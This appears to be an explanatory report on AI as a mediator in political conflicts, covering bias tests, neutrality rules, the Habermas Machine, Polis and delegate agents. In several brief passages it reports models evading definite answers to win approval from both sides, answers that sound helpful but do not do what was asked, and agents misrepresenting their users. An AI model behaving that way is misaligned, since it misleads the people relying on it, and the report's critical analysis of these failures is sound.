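Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 on both sides, which indicates mild approval, between indifference and agreement. Answers on school vouchers and the protection of hate speech reached 0.70 on both sides, while high scores from both sides were harder to get on abortion and healthcare.

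### The price of balance

People liked one-sided answers best when the answers took their own side. On each side, approval was about 0.06 points lower for the balanced answers than for these, a drop of less than 10 per cent. An organisation that offers a balanced model might therefore keep most partisan users, even if a rival offers one that always agrees with them.

Balance reduced approval much more on some issues than it did on average. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion, and liberals' by 14 per cent on cutting police funding. The balanced answers had the same format on every issue, and Stray and colleagues attribute the drop to people's objection to hearing the other side at all. One participant who had read a balanced answer about school vouchers replied that there were "not two sides of this coin". Communities at war probably have more issues like abortion than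 like school vouchers.

People rated balanced answers and answers favouring their own side as about equally fair, with a difference of no more than 2 per cent on average. A high fairness rating from one community is therefore very weak evidence that a text is balanced. The similar ratings may also explain why Hall found that everyone prefers "unslanted" answers, since people may not see an answer that suits them as slanted.

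Approval of a model's responses was significantly lower when the post was politically or emotionally charged than when it was neutral, and the gap was largest for default answers. People in a bitter dispute are unlikely to phrase their questions neutrally, so tests with carefully worded questions will tend to overstate the approval a model would get in mediation.

Stray and colleagues defined the sides by people's positions on each issue, not by party. This matters because many participants held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the left–right divide. The method could be used in a country with quite different divisions, though someone would have to decide which groups count as sides. For disputes with several sides, the researchers suggest dividing the population into *k* positions and guaranteeing representation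 to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of it. With four positions and 1,000 people, a group of 250 would qualify, but a group of 100 might not.

The raters saw texts with no name attached. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning of bias made the same model less persuasive, so a balanced answer could lose some approval once readers learn who built the model. The raters were also judging an answer to a stranger's post, so they had nothing at stake and did not have to give anything up.

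### Evasion and false balance

A rule that rewards approval from both sides may encourage a model to avoid saying anything definite. The frontier excludes an outright refusal if a better answer exists, but it allows an answer that describes both positions well and reaches no conclusion. Participants who disliked a balanced answer were more likely than those who disliked a default one to complain that it was unclear or that it treated two unequal positions as equal. One participant praised a default answer from Grok for stating its view on gun control without sugar-coating it.

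Participants strongly disliked balanced answers only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for default answers and 14 per cent for one-sided ones. Even if evasiveness bothered many people, it did not make them prefer the alternatives.

False balance on facts is a more serious problem. Suppose two communities disagree about how many civilians died in a raid, and strong evidence supports one figure. An answer that gives that figure might score 0.75 on one side and 0.45 on the other, while an answer that calls the number disputed scores 0.64 and 0.62. Both could be on the frontier, and maximum equal approval would select the second. One side could then remove a true statement from the neutral answer by disliking it enough.

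Stray and colleagues reply that they intended the definition for questions of value. They asked whether people favour carbon taxes, for example, not whether the climate is changing. They also argue that most real controversies involve values, even when people seem to be arguing about facts, because people disagree about which sources to trust. They expect the rule to favour accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other and to weak versions of its own.

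This last argument depends on readers being able to tell when an argument is misleading. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, participants misled by a model rated it higher than other participants did. Each side may catch errors that the other misses, but it may also reject accurate claims that hurt its cause. Stray and colleagues accept that only further research can show whether the rule promotes true beliefs.

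They do not think a neutral model has to avoid persuading anyone. A model that avoided persuasion would have to withhold the facts most likely to change a person's mind. They write that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people.

Hall thinks a model should set out the main perspectives where values conflict or the evidence is mixed, but where the evidence is overwhelming, it should say so. In February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and it answered that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed that response. The parties to a mediation may disagree about which questions the evidence has settled, so a mediator needs their consent to how it sorts the questions.

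### Government rules and companies' own tests

The American government has tried to require neutrality through its purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives no method for measuring neutrality. The only "ideological dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, a set of policies that Republicans have campaigned against.

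The Office of Management and Budget set out the details in December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documents, such as a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, and for a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of the company's own bias tests. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, notes that the memo bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure.

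By late 2026, agencies were applying the White House rules unevenly. The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for much of the government, wrote a clause for new AI contracts that took effect on 19 October. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, had complained that an earlier draft relied on vague standards. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and to suspend them at any time. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October is stricter and calls compliance with the White House rules mandatory, although it lets each part of the department adapt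 the contract language.

Disclosure of a model's standing instructions would help communities choose a mediator, because those instructions can change how the model treats each side. A government's certificate of neutrality would be less useful if that government belonged to one of the sides. Democrats, for example, might reasonably ask whether a model that satisfied the Trump administration was neutral or had moved towards the administration's views.

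AI companies also test their own models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an automated test based on the company's idea of objectivity. The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative, according to The Decoder. OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral prompts and moderate bias in answers to emotionally charged ones, which is broadly consistent with PARETO. It also said that its GPT-5 models showed 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors, according to Civic Tech Guide.

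Anthropic tests its models for political bias with pairs of requests that take opposing perspectives on the same topic. One request might ask for the case for stricter voter identification laws and the other for the case against. Automated graders check whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses. The company has reported political bias assessments for each of its models since February 2025. According to Axios's *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic said there was no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

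Automated grading can miss evasion. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, which Anthropic used to check some of its results, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. A partisan who received that answer would probably have noticed the evasion.

Hall objects that the companies let their own models decide what counts as bias. His team found that models' ratings of slant often differed from people's, and he doubts that the public would trust a company's ratings of its own product, even accurate ones. Stray and colleagues add that the companies' tests consider only the American left–right divide and do not ask people for their judgement.

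Outside tests have continued to find a lean. The *Washington Post* examined answers on about 29 sensitive issues in 2026 and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent, and never gave only a right-leaning view. A company can therefore report less bias than before while a good deal remains, particularly when the company and its critics measure different things.

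### Whether a mediator must be neutral

All these tests assume that a mediator should be neutral. In *Which Side Are You On?*, the political scientist Kydd (2003) argues that a neutral mediator is useless for one important task, which is persuading one side to make a concession by warning that the other side will otherwise fight.

In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would go to war. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was telling the truth, but he sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to say this even if it were false. In 1999 Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, helped persuade the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Russian officials had told Milošević to take the threat of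 a ground invasion seriously. Kydd thinks the Serbs believed this because Russia was on their side.

Kydd disputes the idea that a mediator that favours neither side is the most believable. To see why, suppose that two countries dispute 100 square kilometres of land, and one of them, the holder, has 60. If they fight, the holder expects to end up with 40 and to suffer costs as bad, in its view, as losing another 30. The challenger's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. It will prefer war to leaving things as they are if its cost is below 20, so there is a one in two chance that it prefers war.

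The holder does not know the challenger's cost. A mediator has investigated whether the challenger is ready to fight, and its finding is right 60 per cent of the time. The mediator can report this finding honestly or lie. The holder's best offer is to give up 10 square kilometres if it believes the challenger is probably bluffing, and about 18 if it believes the challenger will probably fight.

The following table applies Kydd's formulas to the values from his illustrations, multiplied by 100. A mediator who cares only about peace loses 30 points if war breaks out. The holder's ally also loses 30 points if war breaks out, but gains a point for each square kilometre the holder keeps.

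| What the mediator has learned | What it tells the holder | Chance of war | Peace-only mediator's score | Ally's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably bluffing | Probably bluffing | 20% | −6.0 | 42.0 |
| Probably bluffing | Will probably fight | 3% | −1.0 | 40.6 |
| Will probably fight | Probably bluffing | 30% | −9.0 | 38.0 |
| Will probably fight | Will probably fight | 5% | −1.5 | 40.1 |

A mediator who cares only about peace does better by saying that the challenger will fight, whatever the mediator has learned. The holder can work this out, so it learns nothing from the warning and ignores it, even when the warning is true.

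The ally does better by telling the truth in both cases. If the challenger is probably bluffing, the ally would rather the holder keep more land and accept a somewhat higher risk of war. So when the ally recommends a larger concession, the holder has reason to believe it is necessary.

The mediator's bias must fall within a certain range, which with these values means valuing the holder's land at between 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as the holder does. A mediator with too little bias toward the holder would still exaggerate the danger to keep the peace, while one with too much would advise the holder to stand firm even when war was likely.

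Kydd cites a study by Patrick Regan in which civil wars with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones. This does not show that neutrality prolonged the wars, since neutral outsiders may have intervened in the more difficult ones. Kydd stresses that his model covers only one of a mediator's tasks, giving warnings. Others include making proposals, setting agendas and offering rewards, and a mediator may not need to be biased to do these. A mediator suited to giving warnings is also hard to find, because a close friend of one side often knows little about the other.

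Kydd wrote about diplomats, but his argument would also apply to a language model that meets each side privately and is instructed to get an agreement. If the model told one community that the other would accept nothing less, that community could suspect that it told everyone the same. The Habermas Machine largely avoids this problem because its users judge a text they can read for themselves and do not have to trust its claims about their opponents. PARETO tests the same kind of judgement, so a model could score well on maximum equal approval and still have no credibility when it urges a concession.

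Software might have an advantage over a diplomat because it could in principle keep to a published rule, even one that sometimes lets talks fail. Economists have studied hypothetical mediators that follow a fixed rule, but Kydd considers these unrealistic because a human mediator will abandon the rule whenever a lie would prevent a war. Both sides would still have to be able to check that the program was using the published rule, and a language model is not guaranteed to follow its instructions. A simpler answer would be to give each side its own adviser, though advisers who share their side's views may also share its mistakes.

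### Mediators from inside the conflict

A mediator can also be partial in the sense of belonging to the conflict and having close ties to the people in it. Wehr and Lederach (1991), in *Mediating Conflict in Central America*, call such mediators "insider-partial", in contrast to the "outsider-neutral" mediators common in post-industrial societies. They studied the conflict in Nicaragua between the left-wing Sandinista government and Indian leaders from the Atlantic coast. The Indians wanted to run their own affairs, while the Sandinistas wanted to absorb them into the new revolutionary state, and fighting began in 1981.

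Mediation in Nicaragua depended on *confianza*, a relationship of personal trust. The parties accepted insider-partial mediators because they already knew them and would have to live with them after the talks. John Paul Lederach knew this from experience. *Nicaragua's Homegrown Agents of Peace* (Mehuron, 1991) reports that he was the only foreigner on a team that mediated in the conflict in 1988.

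Kydd's mediator is believable because it wants what the listener wants. An insider-partial mediator may want something else, but is believable because people can hold that person to account for years if the advice turns out to be false. A language model has no relationships with these people to lose, and neither does a company on another continent that can withdraw its product at any time.

Wehr and Lederach recommend mediation teams that include both insiders and neutral outsiders, because insiders know the conflict and stay with it, while outsiders have more distance from it. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used a similar combination, in which insiders checked an outside model's drafts. Stray and colleagues also mention insider-partial mediators, and suggest researchers could study whether an AI that openly holds a particular view might still win broad trust.

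## Whether agreement written by a model can be legitimate

A text can win equal approval from both sides without deserving it. Philosophers and political scientists have debated this problem mainly over the Habermas Machine, whose designers may have misread Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after.

### What Habermas required of deliberation

Habermas holds that exchanging reasons makes a political decision legitimate only if people take part freely and as equals. Suppose two villages share a well, and a farmer from one says that the maize fails without water in August. The other village can check this reason and answer it. If the farmer only wants more water and would ignore any reply, Habermas would call this strategic action rather than communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding.

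Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, emphasises two further requirements. The outcome must stay open to challenge, because the group may have been wrong. The procedure must also be open to challenge, so that participants can object to the question itself or to how the votes are counted.

Habermas required only that people talk to each other as if agreement were possible, because otherwise they have no reason to argue honestly. They did not have to end up agreeing, and in a 2022 article he described consensus as unattainable, according to Palomo Hernández.

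### Whether agreement should be the goal

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but has doubts about the kind of agreement that a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as a goal to steer it towards. Palomo Hernández adds that people can gain from a discussion that ends in disagreement, whereas a machine built to produce agreement has failed if it doesn't produce any.

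In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use "common ground" to mean something weaker than consensus. It can consist of things people accept for the purposes of a conversation without believing them deeply. A group statement could list where members agree and disagree, giving them an agenda for their next discussion. People may also accept an outcome because the process was fair, even if they dislike its content. The essay presents the model's texts as proposals that people can reject, not as binding policy.

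This is a good reply if the system is free to report disagreement. The 2024 machine chose statements by predicting which ones members would prefer, so it would report a deadlock only if it predicted they would prefer a statement that did.

Volpe's objection also has less force against mediation than against deliberation, because a ceasefire can stop the shooting even if enemies accept it for selfish reasons. Mamo, in *Habermas, AI, and more*, points out that Habermas's distinction raises hard questions about human mediation too, because some standard texts in the field present listening both as a condition of mutual understanding and as a technique for satisfying interests efficiently. A model's text may therefore be legitimate as a set of terms that both sides can accept, but not as evidence of what two peoples think after reasoning together.

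### Political choices in the design

Palomo Hernández argues that the designers of the Habermas Machine made political choices when they decided what to train it for, how to combine preferences and what to discuss. They judged it by efficiency, fairness and scale, each of which can be defined in several ways. A faster process, for example, may leave out the stage where people question one another's reasons.

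The agenda is the clearest example. The designers supplied sample questions, and a language model used them to generate the rest. The samples included whether horoscopes are good for people to read and whether to "further" increase taxes on corporations. The word "further" can suggest that taxes have already gone up a lot. The designers also did not publish a definition of the extreme or offensive views that they wanted their filter to prevent. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that a group could use the machine to discuss its own questions.

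His criticism of the voting rule is partly out of date, because he describes the system's idea of fairness as utilitarian, but the 2024 version no longer averaged people's scores. He also complains more generally that the machine takes preferences as given, while deliberation should help people work out what to want. Participants did sometimes change their minds, but he attributes this to the machine's proposals, not to an exchange of arguments. The experiments partly support him, because people who only read one another's opinions did not become less divided.

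Tessler and colleagues reply that a separate voting rule makes the political choice visible. They call the rule a "transparent lever" that designers can adjust, for instance to give a minority more weight, as the veto proposed by Chooi and colleagues would do. A human mediator also weighs the parties' views but may be unable to explain how. However, making the rule visible does little for a community that has no say in setting it.

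### What people lose by talking only to a machine

The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who sit alone and exchange text with a machine are not deliberating. Deliberation depends on mutual respect and acknowledgement, which people build partly through the friction that the machine removes. When an opponent gets upset, for example, the others may learn which values are at stake. Sætra also notes that the 2024 experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another more.

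A model cannot supply this recognition itself, at least on Habermas's terms. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents, because they adapt to what users write but do not reflect on their own norms and change their behavior as a result. A person who wants an enemy to acknowledge a massacre will probably not be satisfied with a well-worded acknowledgement from software.

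Tessler and colleagues accept that people may find it hard to build trust, empathy and reciprocity through private, text-based mediation. But they argue that privacy may also help people speak more honestly, because nobody is there to judge them. Participants in the 2024 experiments often reported learning about other viewpoints. A face-to-face meeting also helps only the people in the room, while its outcome may affect many others who could have taken part online.

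How much these losses matter depends on the purpose of the talks. Tessler and colleagues say that trust and empathy may matter more for resolving a conflict than for drafting a policy. They also warn that a policy may fail if the people who agreed to it do not trust one another. Human caucus mediation has the same weakness when the parties never meet, so organisers could use a model for drafting and still bring people together to discuss the result.

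### A consensus that nobody recognised

Polis is an open-source platform that governments and civic groups, most famously in Taiwan, have used to map opinion. Users submit comments of up to 140 characters and vote on other people's comments, but cannot reply to them. The software records each "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. In this invented example, four residents vote on ideas for their town:

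| Resident | Ban cars from the high street | Build more parking | Open the library later | Plant more trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clara | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Daan | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A standard statistical method finds the main ways the rows differ and turns each row into a point on a map. The software then groups people whose points are close together. Here the main difference is over cars, so Anna and Ben form one group and Clara and Daan the other. Polis next finds the comments with the most agreement in each group and calls them "consensus comments". In both groups, these are the comments about the library and the trees, which are unrelated and don't help to settle the dispute about cars.

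*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) reports that a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam gave up Polis after one experiment because it did not recognise the "consensus" the software had found. The association's leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, saw "no substantive connections between the statements" and thought people could reach consensus only by discussing things in person. The association set out to build its own alternative.

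This is one organisation's experience, and Connor found no other public criticism of the same kind. Polis's co-founder Colin Megill defends the ban on replies by pointing out that most people on social media never write anything, while voting takes very little effort. Megill also said in a 2016 blog post that removing replies produces a table that machines are very good at analysing. Both reasons may be sincere, but the second supports Palomo Hernández's argument, because a choice that suited the software also changed what counts as taking part.

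Polis did not use language models when Connor wrote, though its developers had experimented with Anthropic's Claude on an earlier discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They asked it to summarise residents' comments and then write new ones likely to win consensus. The idea was for participants to vote on these like any other comments, which would also test whether the summaries were accurate.

A model could turn scattered points into a coherent text, which might have satisfied part of de la Rive Box's complaint. Connor worries that this would make matters worse by creating "illusions of consensus". Readers of a fluent joint statement may assume that people wrote it together when they only voted on separate comments. Connor also disputes the developers' assumption that agreement already exists beneath the political manoeuvring and only needs to be found. Two communities that claim the same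 land disagree about the land itself, and better data about their opinions will not remove that disagreement.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Supporters of AI mediation reply that existing methods have serious defects too. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma in which a process can usually achieve any two of participation, equality and deliberation, but not all three. A mass vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but does not require anyone to think the issue through. An online forum lets many people argue, but organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' assembly can give a small group equal voices and time to deliberate, but leaves almost everyone else out.

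AI might ease the trilemma by reducing the resources that careful discussion requires. Landemore's *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* considers this possibility after examining France's Great National Debate of 2019, which tried to involve millions of citizens with little technology. According to Palomo Hernández, Landemore would give up the ideal of one discussion that includes everyone and accept an approximation, such as many small assemblies with changing members. Palomo Hernández thinks the Habermas Machine would lower the standard of deliberation too far.

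Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. A model would write a statement for each table, then look for agreement among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten resulting statements. People could check each stage much more easily than a single text drawn from 1,000 opinions, where it would be hard to tell whether the model had invented some of them.

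The seating plan would then strongly affect which views reach the second round. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 residents belong to a minority. If organisers spread them evenly, each table has two, and if every table's statement follows its majority, the minority's view disappears in the first round. If they sit together, they fill 20 tables and their view reaches the second round. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders began with separate rounds for a similar reason.

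To protect equality, Tessler and colleagues want designers to build explicit principles of fairness into each part of the system. For example, the model that predicts people's preferences should be equally accurate for everyone, and the draft statements should reflect the range of views in the group. The 2024 machine fell short of the second principle because its designers only prevented it from proposing identical statements. Since no design can guarantee fairness, Tessler and colleagues also call for continuous checks on the model's behaviour and for people to step in when it goes wrong.

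They leave some of the hardest questions open, including who should train and run such a system, and whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes. Palomo Hernández also objects that adding more individuals does not connect a discussion to parties, unions and other organisations. In a conflict, a thousand people may endorse a statement without being able to commit their community to it.

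### Tracing and contesting the text

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes remedies for several of these objections but reports no trial of them. The first addresses the complaint that nobody can tell whose views shaped which words. Software would split a statement into short clauses and look for contributions with a similar meaning. Because two people may have made the same point, it would then remove a contribution and have the model rewrite the clause to see whether it changed. A participant might read that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced a clause, with a confidence of 0.78. These steps would take an estimated 25 minutes of computing time with 500 participants and 30 hours with 50,000.

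The paper leaves open whether tracing would increase or erode trust. Between hostile groups, tracing could easily do harm by weakening the anonymity that made the 2024 peacebuilders' dialogue safer and hid which side an idea came from. A safer version might show people only what happened to their own contributions.

Another remedy, a right to contest and revise, answers the objection that outcomes must stay open to challenge. Each participant could challenge three clauses per round, and people from small groups could challenge more. In the paper's example, 200 people discuss transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not vehicles that can carry wheelchairs, so one of those 12 people challenges the clause, and the model offers new wordings to choose from.

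The paper also suggests letting participants force the group to reconsider a text, for instance if 20 per cent of them object. In the transport example that would take 40 people, so the 12 could not do it alone. In a conflict between two communities, organisers could instead set a separate threshold for each.

The evidence is strongest for letting participants challenge the model's drafts, because participants in the Habermas Machine experiments usually preferred the statements it had revised after their critiques. But they rated the text, not the mediator's fairness. A complaints button could raise fairness ratings without improving the text, just as speaking raised the students' ratings even when it was too late to change their goal. Organisers should therefore also publish how many challenges led to changes.

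### Joint control of the system

An audit by both sides answers the objection that a company or convener controls a process nobody else can inspect. Auditors first need to know how the system is supposed to work. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) gives a partial example, a "democratic system card" that describes the Habermas Machine's procedure and limits. One limit is that the machine gives participants no information about the issue, because its design assumes they are already informed. With access to the logs, auditors from each community could also resubmit the same opinions with the communities' names swapped and check whether the model treats them differently.

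The nearest real example is the panel of Israelis and Palestinians who approved the wording of the 2024 statements before the vote. Support for those statements was very high, but the vote had no comparison group without a panel, so the panel's effect on acceptance is unknown.

Joint choice of the model and its instructions answers Palomo Hernández's point about political choices in the design. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* shows how much such choices can matter. It scores each draft with a formula:

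Score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity does the same for minority clusters alone, and erasure measures how much important criticism the draft leaves out. The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1. Here are two drafts with invented scores:

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 0.80 | 0.70 |
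| Coverage | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Diversity | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Erasure | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Score if endorsement has a weight of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score if all four weights are 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Draft A wins if endorsement gets nearly all the weight, and draft B wins if the weights are equal. The paper proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on a range for each weight in advance and sign a "deliberation constitution". Two hostile communities may find it almost as hard to agree on these terms as to settle the dispute that brought them there. They also cannot renegotiate a model's training. They can only choose among existing models and write the standing instructions.

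Some historical evidence suggests that people accept an algorithm more readily after helping to design it. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and other experts helped revise the rules for allocating donated kidneys, after complaints that the old system might treat some groups unfairly. Doctors' and patients' groups widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years. The new rules may also have been better, so the praise does not show that consultation alone made them acceptable.

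Open code lets outsiders check how a system works instead of taking the designers' word for it. Google DeepMind has published the questions and data from its experiments, but Palomo Hernández notes that only DeepMind's own team had tested the machine. Openness alone may not win acceptance, since Polis was already open source when the Dutch association rejected it. Published code also reveals little about what a model learned in training. It would be more useful if both sides could run the same model on their own computers and compare results, because then neither would depend on a company that could change or withdraw it.

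Openness also lets participants word their contributions to sway the statement a model generates, and they may get better at this as they learn how the system works. An audit of the model alone would miss this weakness. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies it and possible defences in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

### Letting an AI take part on one's behalf

The objections are strongest when AI replaces the participants as well as the mediator. On the website Habermolt, a user's AI agent can join deliberations by itself at intervals the user sets, and the user may not know the discussion is taking place. Nobody has to give reasons to another person or listen to another person's reasons, so most of what Habermas required is missing.

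Low and colleagues, who built the site, see it as a way to include people who lack the time to take part. Elected representatives also act for people who are absent, and without the site many users would realistically have no say. But voters know they have a representative, who has to defend decisions in public and can lose office.

Users can correct anything their agent writes, but of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, though many probably never looked. A correction also changes only what the agent does in future, so if the agent has already repeated an error in ten discussions, the user has to find and fix each one. This takes more work when the agent is more active.

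Telling the agent more about its user may not help much either. Low and colleagues found that agents with longer user profiles did not write more distinctive opinions. If anything, the opinions these agents wrote were slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15).

The resulting statements also tended to be vague. Two language models rated how ready the statements were to put into practice, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy), and gave averages of 2.2 and 1.5. Statements written by a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The two judges disagreed sharply about whether the single model's statements represented the agents' views, so it is unclear how much representation would be lost by making statements more specific.

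Low and colleagues warn that agents misrepresenting their users could distort a decision while making it look as though many people had taken part. In a conflict, a person could face threats over a concession an agent made in their name. An organiser who uses agents could treat everything the agents write as a draft and count people as supporters only after they have read and approved the statement.
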